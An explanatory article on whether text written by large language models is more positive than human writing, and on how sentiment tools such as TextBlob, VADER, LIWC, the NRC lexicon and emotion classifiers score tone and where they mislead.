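# Positivity bias in text written by large language models

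## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Positivity bias, in research on large language models, is the tendency of generated text to score as more positive than text people wrote for the same task. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Researchers have reported the bias in reviews, news, chat and survey answers, and some have also reported that human writing varies more in emotion. The studies found biases of different sizes and did not all measure the same thing.

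Reviews of an indoor television antenna help illustrate the difference in tone. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) prints a human review of the antenna beside several by Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta released in December 2024. The human reviewer gave the antenna five stars under the title "Works Well". Most of the review describes the household, which has dropped satellite television, owns two sets but only one tuner, and will need a second antenna. The reviewer's husband held the antenna up and got a clear picture. The reviewer calls it "comparable to our other one in quality and performance". Only about three of the fourteen sentences judge the product, and the reviewer discloses at the end that it came free in exchange for the review.

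The prompt for the plainest generated version contained the product's name, the title and the five-star rating. Llama produced five sentences, each containing praise. They describe easy setup, "great reception on all my local channels" and an amplifier that "really makes a difference", and the last is "Highly recommend!" The generated review is enthusiastic throughout, whereas the human one, though also favourable, reads like a report of a test.

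The prompt makes a difference, though. In another version, the researchers supplied a human review as a style example and left out the star rating, and the generated text included a complaint about tangled cables behind the television. Examples about a single antenna are weak evidence, and Xia and colleagues printed them to illustrate sentence length, not tone.

### Four findings under one name

Sentiment is the positive or negative feeling that a text expresses, as judged by a tool or a reader. Polarity is a score for sentiment. In TextBlob, a software library that many researchers use, polarity runs from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). TextBlob also scores subjectivity from 0 to 1, based on how much the wording expresses opinion rather than fact. "The battery lasts nine hours" should score near zero on both. "A wonderful battery" and "a dreadful battery" are both highly subjective,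 but the first has positive polarity and the second has negative polarity.

"Positivity bias" can refer to at least four findings based on these scores. Machine texts may have a higher average polarity than human texts. They may express fewer negative emotions, such as anger, fear or disgust. They may be closer to neutral, with less positive and negative feeling. Or their scores may vary less from one text to the next.

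The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a score and its group's average. Calculating it means subtracting the average from every score, squaring the results, averaging the squares, and taking the square root.

Any of the four findings can hold without the other three. Each row below gives invented polarity scores for six texts. A score below −0.1 counts as negative, and a score from −0.1 to +0.1 counts as neutral.

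| Writer | Six polarity scores | Average | Negative texts | Neutral texts | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | −0.7, −0.5, −0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Model A | −0.5, −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 | **0.1** | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Model B | −1.0, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0 | **1** | 2 | 0.5 |
| Model C | −0.5, −0.5, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 1.0 | 0.0 | 2 | **3** | 0.5 |
| Model D | −0.4, −0.3, 0.0, 0.0, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.0 | 2 | 2 | **0.3** |

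Counting negative texts would show a positivity bias in model B, but comparing averages would not, because B's single negative text is furious enough to pull its average down. The count is also only a proxy for the finding about emotions. Sadness and anger both have negative polarity, so a study of particular emotions needs a tool that distinguishes them.

A gap between two averages is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the scores in each group vary. The effect size, d, accounts for this by dividing the gap by the groups' common standard deviation. For model A and the humans, d is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2, which psychologists usually call small. If both groups had a standard deviation of 0.1, the same gap would give a d of 1, and their scores would overlap far less.

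Text can gain positive language without losing negative language. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examined student essays edited by language models, using the NRC Lexicon, a word list with labels for positive, negative and particular emotions. Positive language rose by 37 to 54%, and negative language rose by 24 to 38%. Human revisions of the same essays typically changed each category by less than 5%. Because the models added emotional language of both kinds, the essays hardly became more neutral.

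*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different pattern. On VADER, another sentiment tool with a scale from −1 to +1, sentences in the human dataset averaged 0.135, compared with 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o. The models also generally had smaller shares of both negative and neutral sentences than the humans. A claim about "language models" can be too broad, since Gemma and Llama were close to the human average but GPT-4o was well above it.

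Researchers sometimes infer one finding from another. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared model dialogue with two collections of human chat and found that the models' utterances were significantly more positive, except for those of OpenAI's o3 on one collection. The paper adds that this positivity reduces emotional diversity. It may well do so, but a higher average alone does not establish that, as model A shows. Statistical significance also does not show how large the difference is, because with enough utterances a very small d can produce a very small p-value.

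### Comparing like with like

Tone depends on register, the kind of writing used in a particular situation, such as news, reviews or academic prose. Generated hotel advertisements would be much more positive than human obituaries, but that difference could be due to register alone, so it wouldn't show that the model has a positivity bias. Researchers deal with this by building a parallel corpus, which pairs each human text with a machine text on the same prompt or topic.

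Pairing by topic does not remove every difference. In the antenna reviews, for example, a prompt that names the product but omits the rating leaves the verdict open. If the model then writes a favourable review where the human was disappointed, the gap in polarity comes partly from the opinion and only partly from the wording. Whether that should count as bias depends on the study, since a researcher simulating customers will care about the verdicts and one studying style would want to hold them fixed.

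The type of model also matters. A base model is trained only to predict the next word, and it continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The Llama model used for the antenna reviews is a chat model. If only chat models wrote too positively, the further training would be the likely cause, but if base models did so too, some of the cause would have to come from before that training.

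### Human language also leans positive

Human language leans positive, so a positive score for generated text is not unusual in itself. In 1969 the psychologists Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, that people everywhere use positive words more often, and in more varied ways, than negative ones. Their evidence came from small cross-cultural studies.

Researchers ran larger studies once they could count words in bulk. In *Positivity of the English language*, Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011) took the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four collections of English and gathered 50 ratings for every word, from 1 (least happy) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (most happy). "Laughter" rated highest at 8.50 and "terrorist" lowest at 1.30, with "the" at 4.98. Most words in all four lists rated above neutral, but the share varied by register, with 72% for Twitter,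 79% for Google Books, 78% for the *New York Times* and 64% for song lyrics.

In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014), Dodds, Clark and colleagues extended the method to ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Russian. They gathered about five million ratings from native speakers of words from 24 collections of text. In every collection the median word scored above the neutral score of 5, and the bias was nearly as strong among rarer words as among common ones. The result concerns vocabulary as a whole. Dodds and colleagues point out that particular texts can score below neutral, as parts of *Moby-Dick* do.

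Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer objected that the survey might have created part of the effect. It marked the rating scale with cartoon faces, and people tend to see an unsmiling face as slightly negative, which could raise their ratings of neutral words. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Reply to Garcia et al*, answered that words such as "the" and "of" were rated neutral, which would not have happened if the faces had raised all ratings uniformly. They also cited a separate survey of English, in which the median for the words shared by both surveys differed by only 0.07. The words from Google Books average about half a point above neutral, so a distortion of that size could explain only a small part of the positivity. The objection therefore looks weak, although the two surveys could share a flaw.

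Positive words do not always express positive opinions. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (Aithal and Tan, 2021) looked at reviews that gave low ratings to restaurants, films, hotels, products or research papers. Even these contained more positive words than negative ones, partly because people complain indirectly, writing "not great" where they might have written "bad". Only 11.3% of the positive words came directly after a negation, but other phrasings can also reverse a word's meaning, as in "fail to support". A trained classifier labelled 65% of the sentences containing positive words as negative. A tool that only counts words will therefore score an unhappy customer's review as more positive than a human reader would. If people and models differ in how often they complain in this way, the comparison between them will also be inaccurate.

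The question for language models is thus whether their text scores above the human baseline on the same task, measured with the same tool. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) made that comparison with the 1-to-9 word ratings. Human participants and seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, answered questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh. The models answered as members of particular groups, such as a party's supporters or a religious group, and the humans belonged to those groups. The average word rating was 5.60 for the human answers and 5.99 for the models' answers, which puts the models 0.99 points above neutral and 0.39 above the human baseline. The models used "harmony" and "freedom" more often than the humans did, and "violence" and "corruption" less often.

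This supports both a higher average and less use of negative words. But it is a special case, because many of the questions were about war, coups and communal violence, which gave people plenty of negative things to write, and because playing a role may change a model's tone.

### How the claim reached detection research

The bias interested researchers who study detectors, programs that judge whether a human or a machine wrote a text, because tone might be a clue to authorship. Xia and colleagues, who included polarity and subjectivity among 80 linguistic features in their own tests, cite three studies together for "positivity bias". The preprint *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text* (2023), by Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, covers hotel reviews by ChatGPT. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2024), by Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez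 and Vilares, covers English news from six base models. A 2023 study by Margolina and Kolmogorova covers film reviews by the Russian model ruGPT3large.

The evidence from the three cited studies is less uniform than the citation suggests. They cover two languages and several genres, and they use different measures. For example, Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues report more joy and less fear and disgust in the generated news, but differences in particular emotions need not produce a higher average polarity. None of the three studies tested a model released after 2023.

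*CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) uses the same label but cites a partly different set of sources. It defines positivity bias as a more positive tone than that of human-written text, but reports something close to the opposite. When models revised argumentative writing to improve it, polarity fell on all the English texts, though not necessarily below zero. Some of those texts came from ArgRewrite, the same collection of student essays in which *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports a larger percentage rise in positive language than in negative. The two studies used different sentiment tools and prompts, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest different effects on an essay's tone.

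## How TextBlob scores polarity and subjectivity

TextBlob is a free Python library that software engineer Steven Loria began in 2013. It handles routine tasks such as splitting text into sentences and correcting spelling, and one line of code returns a sentiment score. TextBlob's *Tutorial* defines polarity and subjectivity only by their ranges, so a researcher who wants to know what a polarity of 0.39 means has to read the code.

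By default, TextBlob uses a method that Loria took from Pattern, an older library by Tom De Smedt and Walter Daelemans. The method uses a lexicon, a list of words that each have a sentiment score or an emotion label. TextBlob looks up a text's words in the lexicon, adjusts some of the scores to account for neighbouring words, and averages the results.

### The word list

Moro's *Counting Feeling*, a digital humanities study of TextBlob's code, traces the lexicon to online reviews of Dutch books. De Smedt and Daelemans extracted the 1,000 most frequent adjectives from the reviews and scored them by hand, then repeated the work for other languages, including English. They inferred scores for some related words by computer. Moro counts 2,918 entries in the English file, which TextBlob copies unchanged from Pattern. Most entries are adjectives, but some are nouns and verbs, such as "grief", "hate"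 and "win".

Many words have several entries, one for each sense. The copy of *en-sentiment.xml* that comes with the Debian operating system has four entries for "great", with polarities of 1.0 for "very good", 1.0 for "of major significance or importance", 0.4 for large and 0.8 for remarkable. TextBlob averages the entries when it loads the file and doesn't try to work out which sense a writer meant, so "great" gets a polarity of 0.8 and a subjectivity of 0.75. If a word can be more than one part of speech, TextBlob averages within each part of speech first and then across them. "Hollow" has a polarity of −0.2 as an adjective and 0 in both of its noun senses, so it always counts as −0.1.

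A few entries look like mistakes, such as "hazardous" with a polarity of +0.6 and "airheaded" with +0.5. The file's header reports 75% accuracy on a standard collection of English film reviews. Film reviews are full of the opinionated adjectives that the lexicon covers best, and there is no reason to expect the same accuracy on news or academic prose. Sorting reviews into positive and negative is also a coarse test, so even high accuracy on it would not show that a gap of 0.05 between two groups' averages means anything to a reader.

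### From words to a score

De Smedt sets out the calculation in *Source code for _pattern.text*. The program splits the text into words and punctuation marks, converts everything to lower case and works from left to right. It skips any word without an entry rather than counting it as 0, which would pull the average towards neutral.

Neighbouring words can change the score of a listed word in three ways:

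- An adverb such as "very" has an intensity, in this case 1.3. The program multiplies both scores of the next listed word by it and caps the results at 1.
- After "no", "not", "n't" or "never", the program multiplies polarity by −0.5. De Smedt's comment in the code explains that "not good" means slightly bad and "not bad" means slightly good. If an intensifier follows the negation, the program divides by the intensity instead of multiplying.
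- An exclamation mark multiplies the polarity of the latest listed word by 1.25, again with a cap at 1.

The table applies these rules to some short phrases.

| Phrase | How the polarity arises | Polarity | Subjectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | average of 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| very great | 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, capped | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| great! | 0.8 × 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| not great | 0.8 × −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.75 |
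| not very great | 0.8 ÷ 1.3 × −0.5 | −0.31 | 0.58 |
| very harmful | "very" alone, as "harmful" has no entry | 0.2 | 0.3 |

*How to calculate sentiment value in TextBlob library?*, a blog post that goes through TextBlob's own copy of the code, gives the same two scores for "not great". The last row shows a side effect of skipping unlisted words. "Very" has a small positive polarity, which normally disappears when the program merges it with the next listed word. If the next word has no entry, "very" is scored alone and the phrase gets a positive polarity, whether the unlisted word is "helpful" or "harmful".

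TextBlob averages the item scores to get the final score, counting a phrase such as "not very great" as one item. The tutorial's example, "Textblob is amazingly simple to use. What great fun!", has a polarity of 0.392. "Great" contributes 0.8 and "fun!" contributes 0.3 × 1.25, or 0.375. Their sum, 1.175, divided by three is 0.392, so the third item, "amazingly simple", must have contributed 0. Most readers would take "amazingly simple" as praise, but it lowers the TextBlob score, since "What great fun!" alone scores 0.59.

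Ordinary descriptive adjectives have the same effect. "A great gate" scores 0.8, but "a great wooden gate" scores 0.4, because "wooden" has an entry with a polarity of 0 and "gate" has no entry. A writer who describes things in detail can therefore get a lower score than one who only praises them, even if both are equally pleased.

### Scoring two sentences of a review

An invented heater review shows how the parts of the scoring work together: "The heater is handy and very good. It is not great in a hall, and the handle is wobbly."

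The first sentence has two items. "Handy" has a polarity of 0.6 and a subjectivity of 0.9. "Good" has 0.7 and 0.6, which "very" raises to 0.91 and 0.78. The second sentence has only one item, "not great", with −0.4 and 0.75. "Wobbly" has no entry, so the complaint about the handle doesn't affect the score.

Polarity for the whole review is (0.6 + 0.91 − 0.4) ÷ 3, or 0.37. Subjectivity is (0.9 + 0.78 + 0.75) ÷ 3, or 0.81.

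A researcher could also score each sentence separately and average the results. The first sentence gets 0.755 and the second gets −0.4, so the average is 0.18, about half the score of the whole review. The whole-review score is higher because the first sentence has twice as many items and so counts for more. Both procedures are reasonable, but a study that reports "TextBlob polarity" should state which one it used. An average over two or three items also varies more than an average over fifty.

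### Where the score goes wrong

TextBlob's most common failure is probably a word missing from its lexicon. It gives 0.0 to one published example, "This was a helpful example but I would prefer another one", because "helpful" has no entry and the program cannot interpret "would prefer another one". A reader would notice some praise, then some dissatisfaction. "This heater is hopeless garbage" also gets 0.0.

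"Works Well", the title of the human antenna review described earlier, has the same problem, as neither word has an entry. The reviewer also called the antenna "comparable to our other one", and "other" has a polarity of −0.125. The generated review used "great", which has a polarity of 0.8. If people often express approval by reporting that something worked, and models more often use adjectives, TextBlob will exaggerate the difference in how pleased they sound.

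A score of zero can also have several causes. The text may contain no listed words, only neutral ones such as "wooden", or strong words that cancel out. "The hall was wonderful and the host horrible" scores 0, the average of +1 and −1, although the sentence isn't neutral. This matters for the claim that machine text shifts towards neutrality, because a count of texts near zero can include texts that express mixed feelings or use words missing from the lexicon, as well as indifferent ones. TextBlob's source code shows that the analyser can return the matched items along with the averages, so researchers could check the cause.

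#### Negation and word order

TextBlob ignores a negation if an unlisted word of two or more letters comes between it and the scored word, so "not a great heater" scores −0.4 but "never going to be great" scores +0.8. A full stop doesn't cancel a negation because it is only one character long. In "Wobbly? No. Great heater." the "no" therefore carries over into the next sentence, and the praise scores −0.4.

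Some negations contain none of the four words. *Textblob Polarity*, a documentation page for conversational-featurizer, which is software that measures features of conversations, gives the example "Everything in this restaurant was anything but lovely, amazing, wonderful, great!" The sentence is a complaint, but "anything but" has no effect on the score. "Wonderful" counts as 1.0, and the exclamation mark raises "great" to 1.0 as well.

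Moro found that "I love those who hate me" and "I hate those who love me" both score −0.15 in TextBlob. The program does not represent who feels what about whom, so swapping the two verbs does not change the score. Moro concluded that word order is irrelevant to TextBlob, which is slightly too strong because negation and intensifiers depend on order.

#### Sarcasm, technical terms and other people's feelings

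The sarcastic sentence "Great, it hums and wobbles" scores 0.8 because TextBlob's lexicon includes "great" but not "hums" or "wobbles". The code has a rule for "(!)", which a few writers use to signal sarcasm. The rule adds an item with a polarity of 0 and a subjectivity of 1, so it would bring the average polarity closer to neutral without making it negative. If people are sarcastic more often than models, the human texts will score too high, and a comparison will understate any positivity bias.

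Averaging a word's senses gives some technical terms misleading scores. "Hard" has twelve entries, including ones for difficult work, strong drink and consonants made without vibrating the vocal cords. They average −0.29, so every mention of a hard drive makes a computer review's score more negative. "Hazardous waste" scores +0.2 because the odd entry for "hazardous" outweighs the −0.2 for "waste". Pairing texts by topic should remove some of this error because both writers will need the same terms, but some will remain if one writer repeats them more often.

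TextBlob also scores reported opinions as if they were the writer's own. "My neighbour said it was worthless, but she was wrong" defends the product but scores −0.65, the average of "worthless" at −0.8 and "wrong" at −0.5. Similarly, quoting an angry witness lowers the score of an otherwise neutral article. A model that includes fewer quotations than a reporter could therefore seem more positive even if its own sentences have the same tone.

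### What subjectivity measures

TextBlob calculates the subjectivity score by averaging the second number in each entry, over the same items it uses for polarity. Despite its name, the score does not test whether a text states opinions or facts. Negation leaves it unchanged, and "very" raises it.

Some entries don't fit the everyday meaning of "subjective". "Useful" has a subjectivity of 0, although usefulness is a judgement. "Giant", "vast" and "immense" have 1.0, but they describe size, which people can measure. "The hotel has vast gardens and a giant gym" therefore gets the maximum subjectivity of 1.0 and a polarity of 0.

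Promotional writing can score high on both while sticking to facts. Take the sentence "Guests are welcome in our huge gardens and warm halls." It states who may enter, how large the gardens are and whether the halls have heating, all of which a visitor could check. The program matches three words:

| Word | Polarity | Subjectivity |
|---|---|---|
| welcome | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| huge | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| warm | 0.6 | 0.6 |
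| **Average** | **0.6** | **0.8** |

"This heater is hopeless garbage" is pure opinion, but it gets a subjectivity of 0. TextBlob averages the scores of the words it finds in its lexicon, and it finds none in this sentence. A low score can mean that the text is factual, or that it expresses opinions in words outside the lexicon.

The two scores also overlap, because words with extreme polarity, such as "wonderful", "horrible" and "grim", mostly have a subjectivity at or near 1.0. A text with more adjectives like "wonderful" will tend to score higher on both, so a study that finds machine text both more positive and more subjective may have measured one difference in vocabulary twice.

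### The alternative analyser

TextBlob's *Advanced Usage* describes a second analyser, which users have to select themselves. It is a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model, trained on labelled film reviews from NLTK, another Python library for processing language. The classifier learns how often each word occurs in positive and in negative reviews. Given a new text, it drops words of fewer than three letters, including "no", and combines the evidence from the remaining words. It is called "naive" because it treats those words as independent of one another.

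The classifier outputs a label, positive or negative, and a probability for each, but no subjectivity score. The probability expresses how confident the classifier is in the label, not how strong the feeling is. Because the classifier multiplies the evidence from each word, many weak clues can quickly produce high confidence. If the two labels start out equally likely, ten words that are each only 1.6 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones produce odds of about 110 to 1, or a 99% probability that the text is positive.

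TextBlob's default analyser scored Moro's test sentence, a dry academic definition of sentiment analysis, at 0.0 because none of its words were in the lexicon. The naive Bayes analyser gave the same sentence a 99% probability of being positive because its vocabulary was closer to that of positive film reviews than negative ones. Neither result is strong evidence of the sentence's tone.

People sometimes confuse TextBlob's two analysers. The conversational-featurizer documentation attributes TextBlob's polarity score to naive Bayes, but the default is the Pattern method. A study that reports both subjectivity and a polarity score from −1 to +1 almost certainly used the default.

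### Languages other than English

The English lexicon is of little use on text in other languages. It has no entry for the German "gut", for instance, so TextBlob can score a German review as neutral simply because the lexicon contains none of its words.

One solution is a port, a version of the library adapted to another language. The German port, textblob-de, has its own polarity lexicon, and its *Source code for textblob_de.sentiments* lists subjectivity and intensity among the values that the lexicon lacks. Pattern's code sets a missing subjectivity to 0 and a missing intensity to 1, so in those cases German text would appear perfectly objective and the German equivalent of "very" would have no effect. German and English scores are therefore not comparable, even though they use the same scale.

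The other solution is to translate the text into English first. TextBlob used to offer this through Google Translate, but its *API Reference* marks the function as deprecated since version 0.16.0 and directs users to Google's own service. The score then depends on the translator's choice of words. "Es funktioniert gut" could become "It works well", which scores 0.0, or "It works great", which scores 0.8. If a translation system tends to produce one of these phrasings, it will affect human and machine texts alike, and it may erase differences in the original wording.

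## How other sentiment tools work and why they disagree

TextBlob averages word scores, but other tools add them up, count words in categories, or use a trained model to label a whole passage. These methods can give different results for the same text even when each works as designed.

### VADER

VADER is a free sentiment tool for social media. To build its lexicon, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected more than 9,000 candidate words, emoticons, abbreviations and slang terms, and had ten people rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept about 7,500, dropping those that averaged zero or on which the raters disagreed widely. "Okay" has a score of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

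VADER then adjusts the word scores. Hutto and Gilbert set the size of several adjustments by showing people variants of the same tweets, for example with more exclamation marks, and measuring how much the ratings changed. The version by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, uses these main rules:

- "Very" moves the score of the word after it 0.293 further from zero, and "slightly" moves it 0.293 closer.
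- Capital letters move a word's score 0.733 further from zero, unless the whole text is in capitals.
- A negation among the three preceding words multiplies a word's score by −0.74.
- "But" halves the scores of the words before it and raises those after it by 50%.
- Each exclamation mark, up to four, moves the total 0.292 further from zero.

The program adds up the adjusted scores to get a sum, s, and converts it to a compound score between −1 and +1:

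compound = s / √(s² + 15)

"Good" alone has a sum of 1.9 and a compound score of 1.9 ÷ √18.61, or 0.44. "Not good" has a sum of −1.41 and a compound score of −0.34.

The table compares VADER with TextBlob on a few short texts.

| Text | VADER | TextBlob |
|---|---|---|
| not good | −0.34 | −0.35 |
| It works well | 0.27 | 0.0 |
| never going to be great | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| The food here is great, but the service is horrible | −0.49 | −0.1 |

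VADER and TextBlob nearly agree on "not good". They differ on "It works well" because VADER's lexicon includes "well" and TextBlob's doesn't. Both misread "never going to be great". VADER misses the negation because it checks only the three words before "great", and "never" is four words before it. VADER has the same problem with Hutto and Gilbert's own example of a negated sentence, "The food here isn't really all that great", which scores +0.66 under the rules in its code.

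### Why longer texts get more extreme VADER scores

Suppose the word scores in a mildly positive paragraph add up to 3. Its VADER compound score is 3 ÷ √24, or 0.61. Four such paragraphs add up to 12 and score 12 ÷ √159, or 0.95, even though the tone is the same. TextBlob would give the four paragraphs the same score as one, because it divides by the number of scored items.

VADER's sensitivity to length matters when people and models write at different lengths. *A Linguistic Comparison between Human and ChatGPT-Generated Conversations* (Sandler, Choung and colleagues, 2024) compared human dialogues averaging 58 words with GPT-3.5 dialogues averaging 300. The paper didn't use VADER, but its dialogue lengths show how large the effect could be. If both kinds of dialogue had a net word score of 0.05 per word, VADER would give a 58-word dialogue 0.60 and a 300-word dialogue 0.97, a difference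 due entirely to length.

Mildly negative texts likewise move towards −1 as they get longer, so length also affects the spread of scores. If nearly all the texts in a group are positive, making them longer pushes their scores together near +1 and shrinks the standard deviation. If the group is mixed, the scores move towards opposite ends of the scale and the standard deviation grows. A narrower spread in long machine texts may therefore come from the scoring formula rather than the writing.

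Two of the rules also give odd results in long texts. The "but" rule applies to the first "but" in whatever text the program receives, so if it receives an essay with a "but" in the second sentence, it raises nearly every word score by half. When a word is repeated, the code by Hutto and colleagues checks the neighbours of only its first appearance. In "It was not good at first. Now it is good", it reverses the score of both uses of "good" and gives the text −0.59.

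Splitting longer texts into sentences before scoring them reduces these problems, as in the example in VADER's *Features and Updates*. Researchers do not always do this. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), for instance, applied VADER to whole social media posts. VADER also reports the shares of a text that are positive, neutral and negative. These shares do not grow with length the way the compound score does, so a researcher can check whether a gap in compound scores also appears in them.

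The number of texts classed as neutral depends on the score limits the researcher chooses. Hutto and Gilbert counted scores between −0.05 and +0.05 as neutral, whereas VADER's *About the Scoring* gives −0.5 and +0.5, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point. Under the wider limits, a text's word scores must add up to at least 2.24 for it to count as positive, so "The food is good" would be neutral. Two studies could run VADER on the same texts with different limits and reach opposite conclusions about whether the texts had shifted towards neutrality.

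### LIWC

LIWC, short for Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, is a program that psychologists have used for more than two decades. Its dictionary sorts words into categories, and most of its results are percentages of the words in a text. In an example on LIWC's help page, a blog has a positive emotion score of 4.20, which means 4.2% of its words are positive emotion words.

The percentages do not reflect how strong a word is. As Hutto and Gilbert point out, "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" would get the same score, since each contains one positive word. Simple counting also ignores negation, so the "happy" in "not happy" still counts as a positive word.

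LIWC also has a summary score called Tone, which combines positive and negative language into a percentile from 1 to 99, so a score of 66 does not mean that 66% of the words are positive. Scores below 50 suggest a more negative tone. The program may leave a summary score blank if a text is too short, so a comparison of brief replies could lose more texts from whichever group writes less.

Tone and the emotion percentages can lead to different conclusions about the same texts. Sandler and colleagues had pairs of GPT-3.5 chatbots hold conversations based on the same emotional situations as 19,533 human dialogues. Average Tone was 65.7 for the chatbots and 54.4 for the humans, a small to medium difference. But there was no statistically significant difference in the share of positive emotion words (2.40% for the chatbots and 2.36% for the humans) or negative emotion words (1.45% and 1.49%).

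LIWC's measures give different results partly because they count different words. Its emotion categories cover words such as "joy" and "sorrow", while Tone also covers words associated with emotion, such as "birth" and "death". The chatbots seem to have used more favourable language without naming positive feelings more often. A paper could accurately report either a positivity bias or no difference in positive emotion, depending on which measure it used.

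LIWC's percentages are less stable in short texts, although they do not automatically rise with length. One word is 1.7% of a 58-word dialogue and 0.3% of a 300-word dialogue. If every word had the same 2.4% chance of being a positive emotion word, the percentages would have a standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points at 58 words and 0.9 at 300. Scores for the shorter human dialogues would therefore vary more even if both groups wrote in the same way.

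### The NRC lexicon

Saif Mohammad and Peter Turney built the NRC lexicon at the National Research Council Canada by asking online workers which emotions and polarities they associated with each of about 14,000 words. A word can have any number of labels, or none, from a set of eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and two polarities (positive and negative). A program looks up the words in a text and counts their labels, and researchers usually divide the counts by the length of the text.

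The positive and negative counts are separate, so both can rise at once, as they did for the edited essays in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*.

The NRC lexicon's labels describe what a word is associated with, which may differ from what the writer feels. "President", "policy", "system" and "abacus" all have the trust label. A report on the president's tax policy will therefore contain words labelled as trust even if its author thinks the policy is a disaster. Such words are common in formal prose, so if a model writes more formally than people do, the lexicon may show more trust in the model's text even if that text expresses no more confidence in anyone.

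This can turn into a finding about positivity when a researcher groups the emotions into positive and negative. Joy and trust would naturally go in the positive group, and anger, disgust, fear and sadness in the negative one. Anticipation and surprise could go in either or neither. If a model used more trust words but no more joy words, its "positive emotion" score would rise entirely because of its formal vocabulary. Reporting the eight emotions separately would show that only trust had increased.

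### Emotion classifiers

An emotion classifier learns from texts that people have labelled by emotion. Jochen Hartmann, a marketing researcher, released a widely used one in 2022. It is based on DistilRoBERTa, a small language model that represents each word in the context of the words around it. Hartmann trained it on examples from sources such as social media and television dialogue. For each passage, it divides a total probability of 1 among anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral.

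Because a classifier uses context, it may correctly label phrases that word lists get wrong, such as "anything but lovely", but it still makes many mistakes. Hartmann reports 66% accuracy on test examples, compared with 14% for random guessing among seven labels. Researchers often keep only the most probable label, which discards information about mixed feelings. A farewell letter with probabilities of 0.45 for joy and 0.40 for sadness is then counted as joyful.

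The seven categories include four negative emotions but only one that is clearly positive. If a person wrote four texts expressing anger, disgust, fear and sadness, and a model wrote four expressing pride, gratitude, hope and amusement, a classifier that labeled every text sensibly would give the person's texts four different labels and the model's texts only one, "joy". A researcher who measures emotional variety by counting labels would conclude that the person has the wider range, even though both expressed four emotions. A classifier with four positive categories and one negative category would produce the opposite result.

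The label "joy" covers many kinds of positive feeling, while negative feeling is split among four labels. A higher average sentiment score can therefore look like a narrower range of emotions. For the same reason, joy can be the most common emotion even when most emotional texts are not positive.

The model can also process only about 512 tokens (word fragments) at once, or very roughly 400 English words. If the software cuts off the rest, a long review that starts with praise and ends with a complaint may get a label based only on the praise. Splitting the text into shorter pieces avoids this, but the researcher then has to decide how to combine the labels.

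### How well the tools agree with people

In the best-known test of VADER, Hutto and Gilbert had 20 people rate each of about 4,200 tweets and used the average rating as the correct answer. VADER's scores had a correlation of 0.881 with those averages, compared with 0.888 for individual human raters, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When sorting tweets into positive, neutral and negative, VADER had an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for individual raters. F1 combines the share of a tool's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and its maximum is 1.

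These figures give weaker support for using VADER on essays or chatbot answers. The researchers designed the tool around tweets, and 200 of the test tweets were variants they wrote to test features its rules cover. They also noted that other systems' accuracy on three-way classification of social media text tended to be around 60%. VADER's 0.96 is far higher, so the test set may have been unusually easy.

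The same test shows how much the choice of lexicon matters. Hutto and Gilbert ran several other lexicons with VADER's rules, so only the word lists differed. LIWC and three others wrongly scored many tweets as neutral, probably because they lacked the tweets' slang and emoticons. Adding the rules improved these lexicons' correlations by only 5.2% on average.

Newer comparisons favour trained models over word lists. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* tested four approaches on texts that trained annotators had labelled. The table gives the AUC as a percentage, which is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random text with the quality in question than to a random text without it, so 50 is no better than guessing.

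| Method | Resilience in tweets | Empathy in company earnings calls | Polarity of financial news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best word list tested | 71.6 | 67.1 | 71.6 |
| Neural network built for the task | 87.1 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| BERT, a small language model, with further training | 98.6 | 92.2 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions and examples | 94.9 | 94.4 | over 99.99 |

The polarity result is the most relevant to sentiment, and it shows a very large gap between the word list and the language models. GPT-4o's near-perfect score may overstate its ability, because the financial phrases had been public for years before OpenAI released the model in 2024, and their labels could have been in its training data. GPT-4o also did best on the empathy labels, where this explanation is less plausible because the researchers created those labels themselves.

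On some tasks, BERT and GPT-4o were slightly better than a model trained on LIWC's categories. In detecting anxiety in what people wrote about their health care, the LIWC-based model had an AUC of 66.7%, compared with 72.9% for BERT and 71.7% for GPT-4o. More sophisticated tools can still be inaccurate when a feeling is hard to identify from the text.

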